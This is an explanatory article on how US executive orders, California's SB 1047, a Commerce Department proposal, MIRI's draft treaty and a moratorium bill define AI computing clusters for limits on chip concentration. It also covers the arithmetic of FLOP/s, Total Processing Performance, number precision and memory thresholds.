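# Legal definitions of an AI computing cluster for limits on chip concentration

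## What a computing cluster is and what a definition has to settle

An AI computing cluster is a set of specialized processors, joined by a fast network, that can work together on one job, such as training a language model. A concentration limit is a legal cap on how much computing power one cluster may hold without permission or monitoring. Applying such a cap requires deciding which processors belong to the same cluster, and engineering usage doesn't settle that. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a survey of the data center industry, uses "compute cluster" to mean hardware with high-bandwidth connections inside a data center, but notes that such terms have no standard definitions and overlap. The relevant US orders and bills, and one draft treaty, therefore contain their own definitions.

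### From chip to linked campuses

The smallest unit is the AI chip, or accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Engineers count that arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second, so FLOP relates to FLOP/s as distance relates to speed. The H100, a chip from the American company NVIDIA that researchers often use as a yardstick, runs at 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day of uninterrupted work. (NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's data sheet, the speed without sparsity is half that.) NVIDIA reports that its current chip, Rubin, reaches 4,000 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit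 numbers, which is about four H100-equivalents.

Manufacturers mount several chips in one server, which engineers call a node. H100 servers come with four or eight. Operators then stack servers in a rack, a tall metal cabinet. In H100 systems the fastest connections between chips stay within one server, but in newer systems they extend beyond it. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes racks in which up to 72 NVIDIA Blackwell chips share NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range chip-to-chip link. Those 72 chips sit in 18 separate trays, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. A drafter who used the server as the basic unit would count such a rack as 18 small machines, even though its hardware works as one large machine.

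Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) reports 18,000-chip clusters that each fill an entire data center building. Microsoft gave its Atlanta data center two stories to place racks closer together and shorten the cables. The design can put hundreds of thousands of chips on a single network.

Several neighboring buildings make a campus. Hyperion, which Meta (2026) is building in Louisiana, has 11 buildings on 2,700 acres. Descriptions of sites this large are inconsistent. In *Building Prometheus* (2026), Meta's engineers place its Prometheus cluster in several buildings of "a single larger region", while its recruiters call the project a "multi-region data center campus". Researchers also disagree about which buildings to count together. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, treat chips as one system only if they are on a contiguous campus. Epoch AI's catalog of data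 centers groups buildings that lie within roughly 10 km of each other and share a hardware owner or facility operator, whether or not a network joins them. By Epoch's definition, the largest site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s.

Companies have also begun to link campuses. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fiber-optic cable so that both can work on the same training job. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the sites roughly 700 miles apart.

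### Bandwidth and latency

Two quantities describe the links at each of these levels. The first, bandwidth, is the amount of data a link can carry per second, here in gigabits per second (Gbit/s). In an example from Epoch AI, a 10 Gbit/s enterprise internet line can carry one round of training updates for a model with about 560 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) in just under a second. A 400 Gbit/s network card moves the same data in about 0.02 seconds.

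Latency is the time a message takes to travel from one machine to another. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer in optical fiber, so a message from Wisconsin to Atlanta takes at least 5.6 milliseconds. Adding cables increases the bandwidth of that route but doesn't reduce its latency.

Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, combine the two in a standard formula. Leaving out a small fixed overhead, it is:

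delivery time = latency + (message size ÷ bandwidth)

The latency term dominates for short messages and the bandwidth term for long ones. The bandwidths in the table below come from NVIDIA and Meta, and the Blackwell rack's comes from StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. The latencies inside a building come from Bonato and colleagues, and the longer ones come from simple multiplication.

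| Connection | Bandwidth | Latency, one way |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in one H100 node | 7,200 Gbit/s per chip | a few hundred nanoseconds |
| Chips in one 72-chip Blackwell rack | 14,400 Gbit/s per chip | a few hundred nanoseconds |
| Nodes or racks in one building | 400 Gbit/s (H100) or 800 Gbit/s (Blackwell) per chip | microseconds |
| Two linked regions of a Meta cluster | 16 to 48 million Gbit/s, shared by all the chips | 50 microseconds at 10 km, 5.6 milliseconds at 1,100 km |

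NVIDIA's figures for NVLink include traffic in both directions, so the one-way drop in bandwidth from NVLink to the building's network is about ninefold for both H100 and Blackwell. The Meta figure looks so large because it is a total for everything that crosses between the regions. Meta says it typically provides about one unit of capacity out of each local network for every 4.5 units inside it. At that ratio, a chip with an 800 Gbit/s connection would get under 180 Gbit/s if all its neighbors sent data out of the local network at once.

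### Why training needs the network and serving mostly doesn't

In a training run, every chip works on the same model. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that each chip processes its own slice of the training data and shares its results with all the others, and then all of them update the model at the same moment. If one link is slow, the other chips sit idle until the data arrives.

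How often chips must exchange data depends on how engineers split the work. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* distinguishes four methods:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips different training text. The groups need to combine results once per update.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group different layers of the model, and each group passes its output to the next.
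- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only a few of their many sub-networks. Chips holding different sub-networks exchange data in every block of layers.
- Tensor parallelism cuts up the individual matrix multiplications. Chips must synchronize after every one or two of them, so engineers keep this method on links like NVLink.

Large training runs use several kinds of parallelism at once. The Falcon-180B run, for example, combined 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 4,096 chips. A tensor-parallel group has to sit in one node or rack, while the chips in a data-parallel group can be farther apart. Even a small model generates a lot of traffic. Bonato and colleagues counted 202 group exchanges per chip in one training step of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

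Serving users is different because one person's question doesn't depend on another's. A company can run thousands of copies of a finished model, each on its own node or rack, and no copy needs results from any other.

That contrast is only roughly right. The chips running a single copy of a model may exchange data heavily, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* notes that mixture-of-experts models need vast bandwidth between chips. Training jobs also vary in how much they depend on the network. Bonato and colleagues modeled runs on up to 4,096 chips and found that xAI's Grok-1 would run at nearly the same speed over a wide range of network conditions, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was limited mostly by bandwidth. And a growing part of what developers call training is using models to generate practice data, which Epoch AI considers easier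 to spread out than pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

### What a concentration limit is for

A concentration limit is meant to make large training runs impossible, or at least visible, by controlling hardware instead of inspecting software. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are physical objects, so governments can put checkable controls on them more easily than on data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI.

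*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a limit on chip concentration in its draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. To make these rules enforceable, it would also prohibit anyone from gathering more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

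Sixteen H100s together deliver about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s on paper, but Epoch AI assumes that a large training run achieves only 30% of that. At that rate they would need almost seven years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Colossus 2 would need about 40 minutes, if a job of that size could use the whole site efficiently. The 16-chip limit therefore puts the banned runs out of reach of a single unmonitored cluster. It is much weaker against the smaller runs that are supposed to need approval, since 16 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about 24 days.

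The calculation also assumes that the 16 chips work alone. If 100 such groups could cooperate without losing efficiency, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in the same 24 days while each stayed within the limit. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across many sites will work with little loss, and conclude that rules must cover small data centers as well as large ones. Whether this assumption is realistic depends on evidence about multi-site training, but even the possibility makes the counting method at least as important as the number 16.

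### Aggregation rule, threshold and duty-holder

A definition has to settle three things. The aggregation rule determines which chips regulators count together. The threshold is the amount of computing power above which the law regulates those chips. The duty-holder is the person responsible for them, who may be the owner, the operator, a tenant or a user. A limit of "no more than 16 H100-equivalents" is only a threshold, and regulators cannot apply it without a rule for which chips to count together.

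A definition could use any of four main tests to group chips. Under a common-ownership test, regulators add up all the chips that one person or company owns or controls, wherever they are. Under a location test, they add up the chips in the same building, on the same campus or within a set distance. Under a network test, they add up chips joined by links that exceed a set bandwidth or stay below a set latency. Under a combined-capacity test, they add up processing rates, so one Rubin chip counts as much as four H100s, but they still need another rule to decide which chips to include.

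Suppose there are 100 H100s in 25 servers of four. Sixty of the chips are in a northern building and 40 are in a southern building 300 km away. Alder owns 40 of the northern chips and all the southern ones. Birch, an unrelated company, owns the other 20 northern chips. Fast links connect the chips within each of these three groups, but not between groups. The law in this example regulates any cluster above 50 H100-equivalents.

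- Counting by ownership, Alder has 80 chips and the law applies to it. Birch has 20 and is free.
- Counting by building, the northern site has 60 chips and the law applies there, including to Birch's 20. The southern site has 40 and is free.
- Counting by fast network links, the groups have 40, 20 and 40 chips, and the law applies to nobody.

The chips and the threshold are the same in all three cases. A capacity test doesn't settle which chips to count, because a regulator could sum the capacity of 80, 60, 40 or all 100. If the law counts chips by building, it must also name Alder, Birch or their landlord as the permit applicant, because neither company owns 50 chips in the north.

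Three complications make real cases harder than this one. The first is that a company can train one model across several sites. Suppose Alder leases a fiber line between its northern and southern chips and trains a single model on all 80. Drafters then have to decide whether the line turns the two clusters into one, and how fast it must be to do so.

Shared buildings raise a different problem, because chip owners are often not the ones using the chips. Epoch AI cautions in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that operators can run many jobs side by side in one data center or divide it among several users. Pilz and colleagues point out that the country where a supercomputer is located doesn't show who is using it, since many customers rent machines remotely. If Birch rents its 20 chips to Alder, the ownership records stay the same, but the computing power available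 to Alder grows by a quarter.

Alder could transfer its southern chips to a new wholly owned subsidiary without physically changing anything. Each company would then hold 40 chips, and a regulator who read "owner" literally would find neither above 50, although the same managers would still direct all 80.

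## The definitions already written into laws, bills and treaty drafts

Alder would gain nothing from that transfer under most of the definitions drafted so far, because they don't count chips by owner. The five most important texts are Executive Order 14110, California's SB 1047, a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill in Congress. None is in force. Only the Moratorium Act adds up equipment under common control, meaning the power of one company to direct others. The order, the California bill and the Commerce proposal share a formula, but small differences in wording affect whether two linked data centers count as one cluster.

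### The reporting formula in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order, which dealt with AI safety, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster". A report had to give the cluster's existence, its location and its total computing power. The Secretary was supposed to work out which clusters qualified and keep the definition current. Until then a default applied, and a cluster had to meet three conditions at once:

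- Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- They were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". Transitively connected machines are linked directly or through a chain of other linked machines, so two servers can count together without a cable between them.
- They had "a theoretical maximum computing capacity of 10^20" operations per second for training AI.

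The capacity figure equals about 101,000 H100s. It fits with the order's other threshold, which covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster exactly at the limit would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days at its theoretical maximum, or in about 39 days at the 30% that Epoch AI assumes for large runs. The government would therefore have learned from the cluster reports who could train a reportable model within weeks, even before training began. Because the test used the theoretical maximum, idle chips and chips split among many small jobs counted in full.

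The default didn't specify the number format, although chips run faster on shorter numbers. It also left open whether to count the speedup from sparsity, a shortcut that NVIDIA's advertised speed assumes. Counting it would lower the threshold to about 50,500 H100s.

Section 4.2(c) used the same cluster wording again. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models with potential for cyberattacks. By default, a model counted as one of these if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster meeting all three conditions. Read literally, this default would have missed a customer who split a training run of that size between two data centers, each below 10^20 operations per second.

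President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What California and the Commerce Department changed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 borrowed the formula for a different purpose. The final text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), keeps the 100-gigabit link and sets the capacity at "at least 10^20" operations per second. It adds that the machines "can be used for training artificial intelligence", so the definition can cover a cluster that its operator uses only to serve customers. It doesn't require the machines to be in a single data center. Neither did the March version, whose definition appears in the same words and without comment in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

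The bill made the cluster's operator the duty-holder. The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which at first meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The operator then had to:

- identify the customer and the source of payment;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- keep records for seven years and hand them to the state Attorney General on request;
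- be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

The March version would also have made operators publish their prices, but the final text dropped that requirement. The bill set civil penalties for operators of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. A company training its own model on its own cluster had no customer to identify, but the bill's separate duties on developers covered it.

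SB 1047 also told courts to "disregard corporate formalities" when affiliated companies had arranged their structure to escape liability. That provision concerns who is liable after a violation. It doesn't add the chips of two affiliates together, so it doesn't resolve the case of Alder's subsidiary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its own version that same month, in the Federal Register (2024). The proposed rule would have applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a qualifying cluster. A cluster qualified if its machines were "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" and it had a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity". A note specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third,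 a chip's basic step, counts as two operations.

The other two changes are larger. Commerce tripled the link speed and, like California, left out the condition that the cluster be in a single data center. It gave no reason for either change in its notice, which calls the new figures "proposed updated collection parameters" and invites comments on them. A client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), points out the higher link speed in a footnote but doesn't explain it or mention the missing location condition. One plausible guess is that the drafters raised the speed to cover H100 clusters, whose chips typically have 400 Gbit/s connections, and leave out slower general-purpose networks.

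Without the location condition, two campuses joined by fast fiber, like Microsoft's in Wisconsin and Atlanta, could count as one cluster. That depends on whether a long fiber route is "data center networking", a phrase that all three texts use and none defines. If it isn't, the definitions still restrict a cluster's location to some extent. Commerce's proposed regulation contains the phrase, but the request for comments in the same notice describes the test as "networking of over 300 Gbit/s", without "data center".

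The reporting requirement would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone in the United States, so an American company would have had to report a cluster it built abroad. Each quarter, it would have had to notify Commerce of clusters it had acquired or planned to acquire within six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. The question topics listed in the proposal all concern AI models and don't include a cluster's location or size, even though the executive order specifically required that information. Commerce could have added questions, however. It estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. According to Mayer Brown, failing to report could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

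Comments closed on October 11, 2024. Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order it was meant to carry out.

### Two texts that restrict the hardware itself

MIRI is the research group where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement against superintelligence. Its treaty text also appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book that argues for such a ban. The text defines a "covered chip cluster" as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if any one of these is true:

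- They are "physically co-located".
- The bandwidth between separate servers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

The third is a joint-use clause, which counts chips together if they work on the same computing job, whatever the bandwidth or distance between them.

Because MIRI's text joins its three conditions with "or", a company has to avoid all three to fall outside the definition. Under the executive order, avoiding one was enough, for instance by using two data centers. The treaty gives the example of three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, which count as a covered cluster because they hold 24 chips, even if no cable joins them. Two such servers hold 16 chips and stay within the limit.

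MIRI's definition adds up the rated speed of each chip at 16-bit precision, or alternatively its Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. It makes no deduction for a slow network. The threshold is about 6,300 times lower than the American one. According to a footnote on the website, 16 is twice the number the book calls clearly safe. In 2026 MIRI proposed an amendment that also covers memory.

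Negotiators would need to fix the draft's wording. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" covers 17 unconnected H100s in 17 different cities, which would make the three conditions pointless. The examples in the text suggest that MIRI meant something narrower. The definition of an AI chip is also unfinished. It may include hardware repurposed for AI, and the drafters leave the details to a future annex. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and expect governments to negotiate the real text. They write that the political will doesn't yet exist, and no government has adopted the draft.

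The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would restrict buildings instead of chips. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. The Senate bill defines an "artificial intelligence data center" as the buildings, equipment and other stationary items that pass all three of its tests.

The location test covers a single site or "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites". The ownership test requires the same owner or operator, including any entity that "controls, is controlled by, or is under the common control of" that company. The bill applies this "regardless of whether the site is a single-occupant or multi-occupant facility". Under the bill, Alder's new subsidiary would still count with its parent if their chips were on connected sites.

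The last test can be met in two ways. Either the facility serves to develop or run AI models "at scale", or it has both a power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and either dense power (20 kilowatts or more to a single rack) or liquid cooling. The bill doesn't put a number on "at scale" or define what makes two sites "otherwise connected", which could be roads, power lines or fiber cables. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) repeats the definition.

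The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes laws on product safety, workers' share of the gains, electricity bills and the environment, and expressly ends the moratorium. It wouldn't require anyone to switch off or remove chips already installed. It doesn't say who is legally responsible for complying with the building ban or set a fine for breaking it. The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill would also require quarterly public reports on each AI data center and ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers in countries without comparable laws.

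LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists the House bill as H.R. 9442, with 15 Democratic sponsors, and both versions as awaiting action in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the legislation in March as unlikely to advance because most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea. Some Republicans have since become more open to it. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called in November for a moratorium before his party loses its Senate majority. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

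A newer bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, restricts AI systems by what they can do. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it was still in committee when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would permanently forbid any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. MIRI's treaty defines superintelligence in nearly the same way but also limits hardware, so that inspectors have something to check before such a system exists.

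### If the reporting formula carried a ban

Most of these texts wouldn't cap anything. Under the executive order and the Commerce proposal, a company could build clusters of any size as long as it reported them. SB 1047 required operators to know their customers. The Moratorium Act would freeze construction without limiting the chips already running. Only MIRI's draft contains a true concentration limit, and even that allows larger clusters inside monitored facilities. The American formula is the most developed of these definitions, but I think simply turning it into a ban would go badly, for several reasons unrelated to the size of the threshold.

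Loose wording is tolerable in a reporting rule because a company that isn't sure whether its cluster qualifies can file anyway. Commerce estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. A ban at the same threshold would decide whether a company may run about $3 billion worth of chips, going by the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use for H100s. Companies would have a strong reason to design around each word. A company could comply with the executive order's wording by putting 90,000 H100s in each of two data centers, or with the Commerce wording by limiting the links between two halves of a cluster to exactly 300 Gbit/s. The fines in these texts would do little to discourage a company operating at that scale.

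Vague phrases would also be open to legal challenge. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a company facing prosecution would have an obvious argument that "data center networking" is too vague.

A ban would also need to specify more carefully who must comply. The order covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster, so a chip owner and a data center operator might both have reported the same machines. Duplicate reports do no harm, but under a ban each could insist that the other had to remove the chips.

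A ban at the order's threshold would also make some existing clusters illegal on the first day unless it included an exception or a transition period. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, for example, has about 15 times the threshold capacity. A reporting rule would only have required its owner to submit a form.

Finally, Commerce could not have turned its proposed reporting requirement into a cap on clusters just by rewording it. The proposal relied on a power under the Defense Production Act to "obtain such information" and require reports from industry. A cap would need a different legal basis, most likely a new act of Congress.

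### The five definitions compared

In the first three rows, a cluster must pass every test listed. In MIRI's row, chips are grouped if they pass any one of the location or network tests, and the capacity test then applies to the group.

| Text | Location test | Network test | Capacity test | Ownership test | Duty-holder | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Single data center | Over 100 Gbit/s, transitively connected | 10^20 operations per second | None | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | Revoked January 2025 |
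| California SB 1047 | None | Over 100 Gbit/s, transitively connected | At least 10^20 operations per second | None | Operator | Vetoed September 2024 |
| Commerce proposal | None | Over 300 Gbit/s, transitively connected | Over 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity | None | US person who acquires, develops or comes into possession of the cluster | Proposed September 2024, not final when the order fell |
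| MIRI draft treaty | Physically co-located | Over 25 Gbit/s in total between servers, or networked to work together | Over 16 H100-equivalents | None | Governments that join | Unadopted draft |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | One site, or contiguous, adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites | None | None for chips; AI use "at scale", or over 20 megawatts with dense power or liquid cooling | Same owner or operator, including companies under common control | None named for the building ban | In committee in both chambers |

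## Defining a cluster by combined processing capacity

Four of these five definitions contain a capacity test, and the arithmetic behind it is short. A regulator multiplies the number of operations per second that one AI chip can perform by the number of chips in the cluster:

capacity = operations per second per chip × number of chips

If a cluster contains several types of chip, the regulator multiplies the number of chips of each type by that type's processing speed and adds the results. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each running at 990 trillion FLOP/s, has a capacity of 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, just below the American threshold of 10^20.

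Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can determine each chip's speed. NVIDIA lists speeds for the H100 that range from 34 trillion to 3,958 trillion operations per second, so drafters have to specify which speed they mean.

### Which speed to count

Much of that range comes from precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less exact, but a chip can process more of them per second. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 chips at 16 bits and 50,500 at 8 bits.

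The Commerce proposal in the Federal Register set its threshold in "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)" but didn't specify a precision. A company with 70,000 H100s would have been under the threshold at 16 bits and over it at 8 bits. Its lawyers could have pointed to the words "for AI training" and argued that developers have traditionally trained models on 16-bit numbers. The government could have answered that a "theoretical maximum" means the chip's fastest format, and that NVIDIA advertises the H100's 8-bit mode as a way to speed up training. The government's reading looks stronger, but a drafter shouldn't leave the point to a court. At the price that Scher and colleagues give for H100s, the two readings differ by about $1.6 billion worth of chips.

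Commerce had avoided this problem in its 2022 export controls, which, as KPMG (2022) quotes them, define a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision or 200 at 32-bit precision. (A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second.) Doubling the threshold when the bit length halves keeps the rule roughly neutral between formats. A cluster definition could likewise set its threshold at 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits or 2 × 10^20 at 8 bits.

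Sparsity can double the figure again, to 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. The Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, which a German university publishes for users of its machines, confirms that the 8-bit and 16-bit figures both halve without sparsity. The chip's speed is therefore 1,979 trillion at 16 bits with sparsity and also at 8 bits without it. A regulator who takes that number from a brochure also needs to specify the precision and whether it assumes sparsity.

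The last choice is what to count as one operation. A chip multiplies and adds in a single step, and under the Commerce note this counts as two operations. NVIDIA's figures already follow that convention, so 990 trillion FLOP/s means 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second. Without the note, a company could count steps and report half its capacity. A regulator could also overstate capacity by doubling a manufacturer's figure that already counts both operations.

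| How the H100's speed is counted | Operations per second | H100s needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, each multiply-and-add as one operation | 495 trillion | 202,000 |
| 16-bit | 990 trillion | 101,000 |
| 16-bit with sparsity | 1,979 trillion | 50,500 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | 50,500 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 trillion | 25,300 |

All of these are theoretical speeds, and chips doing real work are slower. I think the American texts are right to use the theoretical maximum, because an inspector can calculate it from an inventory and a specification sheet without looking at anyone's software. Achieved speed changes from job to job and depends on how well the operator has tuned its programs. The drawback of using the maximum is that two clusters with identical chips get the same number even if one has a far worse network. MIRI's treaty refers to "effective" computing capacity,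 which sounds like achieved speed, but it bases the figure on the sum of the chips' rated performance, so it would be better to delete "effective".

### Total Processing Performance

TPP handles the precision problem by counting bits as well as operations. The formula comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control agency on selling advanced chips abroad:

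TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The 2 reflects the convention of counting each step as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication. For an H100 at 16-bit precision, the calculation is:

2 × 495 × 16 = 990 × 16 = 15,840

At 8-bit precision, the H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, nearly the same as at 16-bit precision. The chip handles half as many bits twice as fast, so the product stays the same apart from rounding in NVIDIA's published speeds. A threshold of 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision equals 1.6 billion TPP. If Commerce had written its threshold that way, a company with 70,000 H100s would have known it was below the threshold.

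The rule's technical notes base TPP on a chip's theoretical peak speed, excluding sparsity. The Bureau of Industry and Security assumes this peak is the highest value the manufacturer claims. If a chip has different TPP values at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. Without that provision, an exporter could use the H100's 64-bit speed of 67 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,288. That is below 4,800, the TPP at which the rule starts to control a data center chip on speed alone.

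The agency wrote TPP to classify single chips, but exporters already routinely add it up across many chips. According to US trade regulations republished by CustomsMobile, exporters of AI hardware must state the total TPP of each item on a license application, which they calculate by adding the TPP of every chip. MIRI's treaty uses the same sum for clusters.

Dividing a cluster's TPP by 15,840 gives its size in H100-equivalents. This lets one threshold cover chips from different manufacturers, and MIRI's examples of covered clusters include a group of 32 Google chips and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system. But the unit has no single definition. Epoch AI takes a machine's highest speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits, divides it by the H100's 8-bit speed, and warns that the result "isn't a well defined measurement". Its catalog lists Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 37,632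 AMD chips, at 7,283 H100-equivalents. By MIRI's definition, Frontier has about 14,600, because its chips are no faster at 8 bits than at 16 and so compare much better with the H100's 16-bit speed.

MIRI's definition also needs clarifying. Article II of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty sets one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion FLOP/s "or" a TPP of 15,840, without specifying which applies when the two give different results. A chip that performs 500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8 bits counts as about half an H100 by the first measure but slightly more than one by the second, because 2,000 × 8 = 16,000. The treaty could resolve this by using the highest value, as the export rule does. The version that Scher and colleagues published gives 989 trillion and 15,824 instead. The difference is trivial in engineering terms, but the treaty needs a single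 set of figures.

TPP and FLOP/s are also easy to confuse because the same number can appear in both. One H100 has a TPP of 15,840 (990 trillion operations per second × 16 bits), and sixteen H100s together run at 15,840 trillion FLOP/s (990 trillion × 16 chips). The sixteen chips have a combined TPP of 253,440, so confusing the two units leads to an error by a factor of 16.

### From capacity to training time

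Drafters care about operations per second because they determine how soon a cluster can finish a training run:

time = FLOP ÷ (FLOP/s × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that they achieve in practice. It is always below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because hardware fails.

MIRI's notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website estimate how long a cluster at its draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would take to reach the treaty's compute thresholds. They assume 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, which MIRI calls "realistic but optimistic". Sixteen chips at 1,979 trillion operations per second each provide 3.17 × 10^16 operations per second at full utilization and 1.58 × 10^16 at 50%. At the lower speed, the cluster would reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 7.3 days and the ban threshold of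 10^24 FLOP in about two years.

With 16-bit numbers and 30% utilization, the same runs take 24 days and almost seven years, or 3.3 times as long. Precision accounts for a factor of 2 and utilization for a factor of about 1.7. MIRI's assumptions are better for setting a limit, because the chip owner chooses the number format and has a strong incentive to choose a fast one.

The treaty requires a developer to count a training run's operations either in the format it used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a run of 10^22 8-bit operations counts in full. But TPP treats an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one. MIRI's figure of 15,840 trillion FLOP/s for 16 H100s is therefore half the rate at which those chips can approach the treaty's training limits, and anyone checking the limits has to use the 8-bit speed.

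A drafter can also choose the shortest time a forbidden training run should take and calculate the chip limit from that. On MIRI's assumptions, a limit of eight H100s would make a 10^24 FLOP run last at least four years. MIRI mentions eight as a possible later limit but starts at 16, mostly for practical reasons. Very few hobbyists own more than 16 chips, and smaller clusters would be harder for authorities to find. MIRI accepts that someone could complete a 10^22 FLOP run on unmonitored chips, and considers training on that scale probably low in risk, provided governments also restrict AI research.

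The formula measures computation, which is only a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Training it on 16 H100s at MIRI's assumed speed would take eight years. But they point out that better algorithms and data keep making models trained with a given amount of computation more capable, so a limit that rules out a certain kind of model today may not do so in five years. This is one reason the treaty would let its technical body change the numbers.

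### Memory as a second quantity

Processing speed also doesn't measure accelerator memory, the fast storage attached to an AI chip. This memory holds the model's parameters and intermediate results while the chip works. An H100 has 80 GB, enough for 40 billion parameters at 16 bits each if it held nothing else.

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added memory to the treaty's definition of a covered cluster. The definition now includes any cluster with "computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents". The memory threshold is 1,280 GB, or 16 times the H100's 80 GB. MIRI made the change because processing speed alone had not fully captured how much small groups of chips could contribute to training across several sites.

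The two limits are joined by "or", so the one a cluster reaches first applies. NVIDIA's H100 NVL, for example, is slower than the standard H100 but has more memory, at 94 GB. Eighteen of these chips would stay within the treaty's limit on speed, but only 13 would stay within its limit on memory. The gap is wider for the newer H200, which IFP, a think tank that studies technology policy, describes as "essentially a memory-heavy version" of the H100, with the same processor and more advanced memory.

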